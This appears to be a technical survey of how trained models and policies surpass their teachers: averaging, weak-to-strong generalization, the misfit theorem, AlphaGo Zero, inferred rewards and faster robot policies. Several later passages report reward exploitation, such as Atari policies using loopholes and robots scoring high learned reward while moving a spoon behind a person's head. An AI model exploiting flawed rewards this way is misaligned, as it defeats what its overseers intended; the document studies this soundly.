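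In the denoising experiment, each expert had the right belief about a fixed share of the facts and a randomly chosen wrong belief about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The right answer can be the most common one even when only about 20 experts give it, because the other 80 are split among many wrong answers.

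Selection depends on who writes about what. The proof against plain sampling assumes that every expert contributes equally to every subject, but lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model which samples from the mixture can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the share of the data on that question that comes from $a$. So experts who do better on a question must tend to supply more of the data about it. In the simulation, experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts wrote mostly about what they knew, and with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate.

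In principle, selection can correct a misconception that most people share, if those people seldom write about the subject. The simulation is a weak test of this because it appears to have drawn each expert's errors independently, so voting could also have removed them. A labeling project that assigns cases at random gets no benefit from selection, because specialists then label no more of the cases in their field than anyone else does.

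Generalization is the hardest. One expert might know which town a singer was born in, and another which country the town is in, while neither knows the singer's native country. The researchers trained a larger model on single facts and on two-step questions that one expert could answer alone, then tested it on questions that needed two experts. It got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When the model first wrote out the intermediate step, such as the town, it got more than 60% right. Writing out the step reduces the problem to selection, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knew. No labeler could have given these answers, so the model did more than remove noise from the labels.

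### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging and voting remove errors that differ between people or between occasions. An error that everyone shares remains, however many labelers there are. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) contains a formula for the case where $m$ experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation $\eta$. It implies that together they are worth

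$$\frac{m}{1 + \eta\,(m-1)}$$

independent experts. If $\eta$ is zero, accuracy approaches perfection as experts are added. If $\eta$ is 0.1, no number of experts is worth more than ten independent ones. AI models can be much more alike than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of .77 between the errors of different AI forecasters, at which three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (The paper gives 1.3, which is the formula's limit for any number of forecasters.)

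A vote can also make a shared error worse. Suppose radiologists recognize one kind of faint fracture 40% of the time and otherwise report no fracture. A policy that samples in proportion to their labels finds 40% of these fractures, while one that always gives the most likely answer finds none. In the simulation by Abreu and colleagues, the right answer could win with 20% of the votes because the wrong votes were split among different answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half of the votes.

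Goldberg quotes a similar warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information is worth, a linear model of them will weight it wrongly too. In Goldberg's data, the more consistent psychologists, those whose ratings a linear model could predict best, were no more accurate than the others.

If averaging explains why a policy is better than its labels, the policy's corrections should cluster in cases where labelers contradict one another or where the same person gives different answers on different days. A team can check this by having several people label the same sample of cases and having some of them relabel it a few weeks later without seeing their earlier answers. The policy should mostly match the most common answer. It should therefore disagree with individual labels much more than with the majority of a large panel, and it should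 have little or no advantage over that panel, as in Goldberg's study of 29 psychologists. Selection is an exception, because a policy that has learned mainly from specialists may be right to agree with them rather than with the majority.

A policy's apparent corrections may be wrong even when they fall in cases that labelers dispute, because those cases are often hard and the policy makes more mistakes on them too. Where the corrections fall is more useful for ruling out averaging as their cause. If labelers agree with one another and give the same answer a month later, there is no noise to average out, so a policy that disagrees with them has either made a mistake or learned something from another source, such as the data it was trained on before their labels.

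## How a strong student corrects a weaker teacher

Developers first pretrain a large language model by training it to predict enormous amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of labeled examples for a particular task. If the labels are poor but the model learned the subject in pretraining, it may still learn from them which task the labelers intended and do it better than they did. Unlike averaging, this can correct mistakes that all the labelers share.

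### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned this teacher on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, gave a ceiling for the student's score. Their measure of success is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers:

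$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every pairing. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. On chess, recovery was close to zero with the weakest teachers but could pass 40% when the student was only a little larger than its teacher. On preferences, the task used to train reward models, recovery was usually only about 10%.

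The pretraining text probably covered many of the language questions, so the students may already have trained on better answers than their teachers gave. A test with photographs avoids this problem, because the student had trained on images without category labels. Its teacher, an older program, AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42% of the gap.

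Burns and colleagues also counted how often student and teacher agreed. Agreement was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students had copied some of its errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. The team then added a confidence term to the training, which reinforces the student's confident answers even when they contradict the teacher. This reduced agreement mainly when the teacher was wrong. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence term raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

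### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a formula for how much a student improves on its teacher. It applies to numerical predictions, such as a severity score for a fracture, and measures error as the average squared difference. The misfit is the error that the student still makes on the teacher's labels after training on them. Under the theorem's assumptions,

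$$\text{student's true error} \le \text{teacher's true error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point and the average squared difference between two sets as a squared distance. Let $T$ be the teacher's predictions, $G$ the true answers and $S$ the trained student's predictions. The student can reach only some points, and the theorem assumes that $G$ is one of them. It also assumes that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that everything on a straight line between two reachable points is reachable too. This holds if developers train only a final layer that computes a weighted sum of fixed features. Training on the teacher's labels takes the student to the reachable point nearest $T$. The rest follows in four steps:

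1. Move the student from $S$ a small fraction $t$ of the way toward the truth $G$. Because the set is convex, the new point is still reachable.
2. $S$ was already the nearest reachable point to $T$, so this move can't bring the student closer to the teacher: $\|S + t(G-S) - T\|^2 \ge \|S-T\|^2$.
3. Expand the left side, cancel $\|S-T\|^2$ and divide by $t$. This gives $2\langle G-S,\, S-T\rangle + t\|G-S\|^2 \ge 0$, where the angle brackets stand for the average product over all cases. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the second part vanishes, so $\langle G-S,\, S-T\rangle$ can't be negative.
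4. The teacher's error is $\|G-T\|^2 = \|G-S\|^2 + \|S-T\|^2 + 2\langle G-S,\, S-T\rangle$. The last part is zero or more, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

The triangle between teacher, student and truth has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. Pythagoras's theorem therefore becomes an inequality, in which the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to truth.

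Suppose the teacher scores every rib fracture about 0.42 too high. It also adds about 0.35 for fractures on the left and subtracts 0.35 for those on the right, though the side makes no difference to the true severity. With equal numbers on each side, the teacher's mean squared error is 0.42² + 0.35², or about 0.30. A student whose features carry no information about the side can't reproduce the left-right error, which averages out in training. The mean squared difference between its scores and the teacher's is therefore 0.12. The student does learn the constant error, so its own mean squared error is 0.18.

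The student therefore improves only by failing to fit some of the teacher's errors. A student that could reproduce the teacher exactly would have no misfit, and so no guaranteed gain. Copying can fail even when the two models are alike. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher, but too few labels to determine an exact copy.

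The gain can be large in some idealized networks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold drop in the teacher's error corresponds to a hundredfold drop in the student's. The gain is smaller or disappears under other stopping times and targets.

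### When disagreement is not improvement

Under four assumptions, the theorem lets us use misfit to measure improvement without correct labels. Without those assumptions, a student can disagree with its teacher and be worse.

If the student can't represent the true function, its misfit with the teacher can be new error. When the teacher is perfect, for example, any misfit is error. Charikar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations by making the larger network the teacher and the smaller one the student. The misfit then almost exactly matched the loss in accuracy, as it had matched the gain when the smaller network was the teacher.

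They also proved a version for students that can almost reach the truth, but the extra error grows with the square root of the remaining distance. In the example with errors of 0.30 and 0.12, suppose the student's best possible predictions still have an error of 0.01. The extra terms in the proof then come to about 0.24, twice the misfit, so the proof no longer guarantees any improvement.

The problem also occurs with real data. When Charikar and colleagues trained models to predict the solubility of molecules, the average misfit was larger than the teacher's error for four of eight teachers. That can't happen if the student can represent the truth and has unlimited data. On all three of their molecular datasets, the students' errors were higher than the simple formula allows. The formula still helped in choosing between students, because the one with the lowest predicted error was the best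 on two of the three datasets.

Without convexity, a student can choose the wrong answer even when it could give the right one. Suppose the true answer is 1, the teacher gives 0.4, and the student can answer only 0 or 1. The student answers 0 because that is closer to the teacher's label. The teacher's error is 0.36 and the misfit is 0.16, so the formula would put the student's error at 0.20 or less, but it is actually 1. Fine-tuning a whole neural network isn't convex either, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues. The formula sometimes holds anyway. In simulations where Charikar and colleagues broke convexity by passing the student's output through a curved function, the gain still followed the misfit.

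The theorem also depends on squared error, and it doesn't rule out a student that does worse than its teacher on yes-or-no questions. If the teacher gets 30 of 100 such questions wrong and the student disagrees with it on 12, the student makes 18 mistakes if it is right on all 12 and 42 if it is wrong on all 12.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. The student is a weighted average of $k$ simple classifiers, trained to minimize a measure of its distance from the teacher in which the two swap their usual roles. The formula then holds up to an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. It guarantees that the student's probabilities improve, which need not mean more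 correct answers. On real language and image tasks, the misfit was larger than the gain. The two matched more closely when the researchers scored the models against the best strong model instead of the correct labels, so much of the difference probably arises because even the best strong model can't fully match those labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) don't assume convexity or that the student can represent the truth. They consider all the teachers that could have produced a given student. If the student's predictions equal the average of those teachers' predictions, the expected gain equals the expected misfit. Otherwise the formula has an extra error term that depends on how far the student is from that average. In a linear example with a very large student, the gain approaches $B(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the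 variance of the teachers' weights and $\gamma < 1$ is the ratio of training examples to input features. More examples reduce the gain because the student reproduces more of its own teacher's quirks. The gain comes from averaging out differences between possible teachers, so the student doesn't correct mistakes they share.

The last assumption is that the student only fits the labels, and training for reward breaks it. Suppose a teacher gives a fracture a severity of 1.5 when the true value is 2. A student that can give any score, and only fits the label, also answers 1.5. If a reward for low scores then pushes the answer down to 1, the misfit is 0.25 and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1. A different reward might push the answer up to 2, with the same misfit and no error. In both cases step 2 of the proof fails, because the student is no longer at the reachable point nearest the teacher.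 A policy's distance from its labels after reward training is therefore not evidence of improvement, whichever reward it trained on.

Burns and colleagues' confidence term breaks the same assumption, but it doesn't always help. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried it with GPT-2 as the teacher and Qwen-14B, a much larger model, as the student. On science questions, it raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it lowered the student's accuracy. The teacher scored 64.9%, a student trained on its labels alone scored 65.9%, and a student trained with the confidence term scored 62.2%. With a better teacher, which scored 78.9%, the term helped on BoolQ too. One explanation is that a very poor teacher leaves the student confident in wrong answers, which the term then reinforces.

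### When the student learns the teacher's mistakes

If a student can predict what its teacher will say, right or wrong, it can fit the labels without doing the task any better. Plain imitation should lead to this when data is unlimited and the student is able to copy the teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that learn to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. The best such training can produce is the weak teacher itself, or a target derived from it.

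How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends heavily on how predictable they are. Burns and colleagues tested this by fitting simple classifiers to features that a language model had computed for science questions. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes and barely improved on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to match the teacher's error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. On other tasks, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students quickly learned this simple error.

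They also made the teacher easy to copy by adding its verdict to every question, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from about 80% to about 5% with it. The student was as capable as before and the labels were no worse, so the drop came from the teacher being easier to predict.

The mistakes often appear late in training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on preferences tended to rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point required correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of a small image-recognition network. The student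 corrects the teacher's labels early when data is plentiful, though further training can undo the correction. If data is scarce, overfitting can be harmless or harmful, depending on how much data there is.

More labels don't necessarily fix a systematic error. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher may come to rely on the background. In the paper's model, a student with enough teacher labels always improves on its teacher if unusual cases, such as a cow on sand, are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the images it labels for the student. If the two proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can disappear even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the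 cases where it was most confident improved results on several image benchmarks, especially when the difference was large.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for linear regression. The student can filter out much of the teacher's random variation, but anything the teacher cannot represent also limits the student, even if the student could have learned it from correct labels.

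A student's internal activations can contain more accurate information than its answers do. Burns and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the activations of large models, using correct labels. It was right 72% of the time on average, but 78% if the model had first been fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels, so even flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The 78% was noticeably better than the answers of the students fine-tuned on those weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%.

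Human labelers may be easier to copy than the small models in these experiments. A language model pretrained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people will say, including their misconceptions, and much less to predict the odd mistakes of a smaller model. For this reason, Burns and colleagues note that their results may be too optimistic. The added-sentence test is an extreme case, because few real datasets put the label in the question, but it gives an idea of how much of the student's improvement over its teacher could be lost when the teacher is easy to copy.

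### Choosing which labels to use

One way to limit copying is to train on fewer of the teacher's labels. Lang and colleagues used other datasets with correct labels to train a classifier that estimated whether the student already knew the answer to a question. When the estimate was high, they replaced the teacher's label with the student's own answer. Otherwise, they kept the teacher's label but adjusted it toward the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher, this raised accuracy on BoolQ to 68.6%, from 65.9% with plain fine-tuning. Most of the gap to the 89.9% ceiling remained.

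In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) estimate whether each of the teacher's answers is correct. They record the activations in the teacher's last layer as it finishes an answer. Using questions with known answers, they train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from these activations whether the answer is correct. The trust function then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores. The method needs correct labels for a similar task but none for the new questions. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

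Their recovery figure compares the student with its own score before training, not with its teacher. Zero means that training added nothing, and 100% means that it added as much as the same number of correct labels. The ranges below cover different pairs of teacher and student:

| Task | Recovery with randomly chosen teacher labels | Recovery with the most trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 12–91% | 93–114% |
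| Mathematics | 73–85% | 89–93% |
| Chess puzzles | 70–96% | 76–110% |

These figures aren't comparable with the gap recovered in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. On general knowledge, for example, the largest student already scored 79.4% before training, while its teacher scored 52.6%. Correct labels took the student to 87.0%. Measured from the teacher's score, the student would have "recovered" 78% of the gap before it had seen a single label. (The mathematics students learned by reinforcement learning, so the misfit theorem wouldn't apply to them in any case.)

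In chess, some students did better with the teacher's trusted labels than with the dataset's own. The largest student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on trusted moves, compared with 39.9% after training on the dataset's moves for an equal number of puzzles. Its teacher solved only 6.9%. About 95% of the trusted moves matched the dataset's listed best move. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined the rest with the chess engine Stockfish, which often rated the teacher's move as stronger than the listed one. The paper reports that 66.1% of the retained moves led to a winning checkmate.

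The team then kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the dataset's. This changed only 4.73% of the labels, yet all four students got worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. The drops are small, but they fit Stockfish's evaluation that many of the supposedly wrong moves were good. With the dataset's moves, the largest student still solved 43.6%, so most of its advantage came from the trust function's selection of puzzles. Those puzzles were easier than average, but that doesn't explain the largest student's result, since it solved only 35.9% when trained on randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty with the teacher's labels.

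## How reward takes a policy beyond its demonstrators

A student model that corrects its teacher draws mostly on what it learned in pretraining. But training for reward can produce skills that neither the policy nor its demonstrators had, because it reinforces actions that earn reward, whether or not a person would have chosen them. AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program from 2017, is the clearest example.

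Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared two neural networks of the same design in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One learned to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. The other started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

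Ranking the two networks by agreement with professionals would have put the weaker player first. But low agreement wasn't a sign of strength either. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched the professionals slightly more often than the smaller one, in 51.3% of positions. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but had started from human games.

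In each position, AlphaGo Zero simulated 1,600 continuations, using its network to choose them. This search usually found a stronger move than the network's first choice. The program played each game to the end this way, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had favored and to predict the winner, which made the next search stronger.

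Because the rules of Go define a win, the final count settled which player was better, and no expert had to judge the moves. But the result of a game doesn't show which of the winner's moves were good. A player can win despite several blunders, or play a brilliant move too late to matter. Deciding whether a particular departure from the demonstrators' play helped requires estimating how much it changed the expected result.

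### Adding up the departures

The performance difference lemma is an exact formula for how such changes add up. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it back to Howard's work of 1960. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it in this form:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

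- $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J(\pi')$ is the same for the new policy $\pi'$.
- $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the task, so a discount of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. If a task has a fixed number of steps and no discount, that number takes the place of the factor.
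- $s$ is a state, such as a board position, and $d_{\pi'}$ is how often the new policy visits each state.
- $a$ is the action that the new policy takes there.
- $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of that action. It is the expected result if the demonstrator takes over right after the action, minus the expected result if the demonstrator plays from $s$ onward.

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, prove the fixed-length version by handing the task from the demonstrator to the new policy one step at a time. The new policy takes the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator takes the rest, so at $t = 0$ the demonstrator does everything. Raising $t$ by one gives the new policy one more step, in a state it reached itself, and changes the expected result by the advantage of that step. Once the new policy takes every step, these changes add up to the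 full difference in expected result between the two policies.

If the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, every step on which the two policies agree has an advantage of zero. The whole difference then comes from the departures. Suppose a new policy departs from its demonstrator in 15% of steps. In 10% of steps the departure is worth +0.2, and in 5% it is worth −0.5. The average per step is

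$$0.10 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.05 \times 0.5 = -0.005$$

Over 100 steps, the new policy ends up half a point behind the demonstrator, although two-thirds of its departures were good. With yes-or-no labels, being right in more than half of the disputes was enough to be more accurate than the labels, but in a sequence of actions the size of each gain or loss matters too.

The frequencies have to come from the states the new policy visits. Suppose the bad departures happen in positions the demonstrator reaches in only 1% of steps, and the new policy's other moves lead it there more often. Someone who checked the new policy on recordings of the demonstrator would calculate 0.10 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 0.5 = +0.015 per step and expect a gain of 1.5 points, when the real result is a loss of 0.5. Another version of the lemma, which is also exact, uses the demonstrator's states but measures each action by how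 well the new policy would do afterward. This check matches neither version because it combines the demonstrator's states with the demonstrator's expected results.

A departure with a negative advantage can still belong to a good plan. A Go player might sacrifice some stones to prepare an attack that the demonstrator couldn't carry out. If the demonstrator took over right after the sacrifice, the stones would be wasted, so the sacrifice might have an advantage of −0.3. The attack that follows might have an advantage of +0.6. A reviewer who rejected every departure with a negative advantage would reject the sacrifice and lose the attack that depends on it.

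Kakade and Langford used the lemma to argue for changing a policy gradually. In their method, the agent follows the new policy with a small probability at each step and the old policy otherwise. If the new policy's actions have a positive average advantage in the states the old policy visits, a small enough probability guarantees an improvement. The gain grows in proportion to the probability, while the possible harm from reaching unfamiliar states grows roughly with its square. Switching completely to the new policy can therefore make results worse even when a small change would improve them.

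### Learning from a poor demonstrator

Chang and colleagues wanted a method that would work even with a bad demonstrator. Earlier methods of this kind guaranteed only that the learner would do nearly as well as the demonstrator. One of the tasks Chang and colleagues used was parsing, in which a program reads a sentence from left to right and decides which word each word depends on.

In their method, the learner first parses part of the sentence on its own, so that it practices in states it will actually reach. It then tries every possible next step. After each one, either the demonstrator or the learner, chosen with equal probability, finishes the parse. The method scores each step by how much the finished parse differs from the correct one, and the learner trains to choose the step with the smallest difference.

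The table gives the share of words that the trained parser attached correctly. The arbitrary demonstrator picked any legal step without regard to the sentence.

| Who finished the sentence during training | Best possible demonstrator | Arbitrary demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 90.7% | 75.8% |
| Demonstrator or learner, at random | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| Learner | 86.9% | 87.5% |

When an arbitrary demonstrator finishes every parse, a good step can look worthless because the demonstrator's later steps fail to build on it. Letting the learner finish half the time removed most of that problem. The learner could do so well with a useless demonstrator because its steps were scored against correct parses, which supplied the information the demonstrator lacked.

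In theory, a learner that can predict the costs well will either perform about as well as the demonstrator, with little to gain from changing any single decision, or perform substantially better. Even a learner that is much better than its demonstrator can still be poor if the demonstrator was terrible. Chang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change improves doubles with each extra step in the task.

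### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Many tasks have neither a final score nor a set of correct answers. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from demonstrations the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, then trains a policy on that reward. The usual approach looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to ideal, so the reward also favors the demonstrator's mistakes. If a novice driver brakes late at every corner, a reward that makes this driving look ideal has to favor late braking.

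Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, has four steps:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. The program draws thousands of pairs of short clips, one from a worse demonstration and one from a better one.
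3. A neural network scores every frame, and the program adds up the scores in each clip. If the totals are $R_i$ for the worse clip and $R_j$ for the better one, the model's probability that the second is better is $e^{R_j}/(e^{R_i}+e^{R_j})$. Training raises this probability.
4. A new policy learns by trial and error to collect as high a total as it can.

Suppose a toy car covers 10, 20 and 30 meters in three demonstrations, and the longer runs are ranked higher. A score that rises with every meter fits this ranking. It also gives a 100-meter run a higher total than any demonstration, so it rewards the policy for going farther than its demonstrator did.

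Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. Partly trained programs supplied 12 demonstrations for each game, and the true game score supplied the ranking, but the researchers hid the score display from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro. In Hero it scored nothing, while the best demonstration had scored 13,235. (Each result is the best of three training runs, which probably flatters the method.)

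T-REX also worked with human input, though less reliably. With demonstrations by novice players, it beat the best human demonstration in three of five games. In another test, online workers ranked the program-made demonstrations by watching pairs of videos. They ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

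A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. The researchers compared the learned reward with the true score on play much better than the demonstrations. The two matched well in five games and poorly in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, the policy reached 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, by scoring repeatedly from luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained that trick, so the policy may have succeeded more by luck than because the learned reward captured what the demonstrators intended.

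### Rankings made from noise

Rankings take work, and people sometimes get them wrong. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate them automatically with a method called D-REX:

1. A policy learns to imitate the demonstrator.
2. The imitation plays many times with random actions mixed in. For Atari games, the random share ranged from 2% to 100% of steps.
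3. The program ranks the results by noise, on the assumption that more random play is worse.
4. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking and trains a new policy on it.

D-REX was tested on seven Atari games and two tasks in which simulated robots learn to move, and it beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. It scored −9.5 in Pong, where the average demonstration scored 3.7. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 973 against 188 for the best demonstration. Its average gain over the best demonstration in the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q\*bert, where it exploited a known loophole.

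Adding noise can show which parts of a demonstrator's behavior are deliberate, but not whether they are useful. If a demonstrator takes a pointless detour every time, the imitating policy learns the detour, and random actions disrupt it. The detour is then more common in the runs with less noise, which D-REX ranks higher, so the learned reward may favor it. D-REX therefore seems better suited to clumsy demonstrators than to ones with consistent bad habits.

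The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which a policy trained on an inferred reward will beat its demonstrator. It assumes that the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The policy outperforms the demonstrations $D$ if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J$ is total true reward and $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, so the left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of it. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference, across features, between the amounts the learned policy and $\pi^*$ accumulate, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the inferred reward in any state.

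The proof compares the learned policy with the best one. Under the inferred reward, their totals differ by at most $\epsilon_\Phi$. Each policy's total under the inferred reward can also be off by up to $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, so this error counts twice. If $\epsilon_\Phi + 2\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy, the learned policy must outperform the demonstrator.

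Suppose the best policy would earn 60 points and the demonstrator earns 50, a gap of 10, with a discount of 0.99 and $\epsilon_\Phi$ close to zero. If the inferred reward is never off by more than 0.01, the right side is about 2, and improvement is guaranteed. If the reward is off by 0.06 in even one kind of state, the right side rises to about 12, which exceeds the gap, and the guarantee no longer holds. A policy may still improve without the guarantee, but the condition can't be confirmed from demonstrations alone, because it also covers states that no demonstration reached.

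### Rewards that fit the wrong feature

A learned reward can rank nearly all of its training comparisons correctly and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They trained each reward model on 52,326 pairs of attempts, using the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

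| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the bad policy had a higher total learned reward than the good one, so the failures came from that reward, not from poor reinforcement learning.

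In the feeding examples, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a successful attempt reduced both its distance to the mouth and its front-to-back coordinate. The reward model learned to rely on the coordinate, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the examples, but it gave a high score to a folded arm that was also spinning fast.

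These results fit the condition in the D-REX proof, whose guarantee depends on the reward's largest error anywhere. The new pairs in the accuracy test came from the same kinds of attempts as the training pairs, so high accuracy showed only that the reward was reliable on those kinds of attempts. A policy that searches for high reward is likely to find the states where the reward is too high. Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicted how well the final policy would do. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speed, helped greatly in the reaching task. But this requires already knowing which features matter, and the resulting policy still needs to be tested in the states it visits.

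### Robots that outdo their operators

People who steer robots by remote control usually move slowly, and so do policies that imitate them. Time is easy to measure, so speed is one of the simpler ways for a policy to surpass a human demonstrator.

Faster execution doesn't always require reward training. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran imitation policies at higher speed, slowing automatically for delicate actions such as closing the gripper. It measured success, time and a combined score that rewards quick successes and penalizes failures. On physical hardware, the robots worked up to 3.2 times as fast as in the demonstrations, and in simulation up to four times as fast. The engineers had decided in advance that the robot should be faster, so the policy did not have to learn that.

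*SpeedAug* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used reward training to find the right speed. The method sped up the demonstrations by random amounts, trained a policy to imitate the results, and then rewarded it for completing the task, with a discount that made the reward larger for finishing sooner. In simulation, the policies finished two to three times as fast as ones that imitated the original demonstrations, and succeeded more than 99% of the time. On a real robot that picked up and placed objects, 16 minutes of practice increased tasks completed per unit of time by a factor of 1.8 without lowering the success rate.

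The success rate needs to be measured separately because this reward can favor a fast policy that often fails over a slower, reliable one. With a discount of 0.99 per step, finishing in 200 steps earns 0.13 and finishing in 100 steps earns 0.37. A policy that finished in 100 steps in 40% of attempts and failed in the rest would average 0.15, more than one that always succeeded in 200 steps. A discount closer to 1 reduces this problem but also weakens the incentive to speed up.

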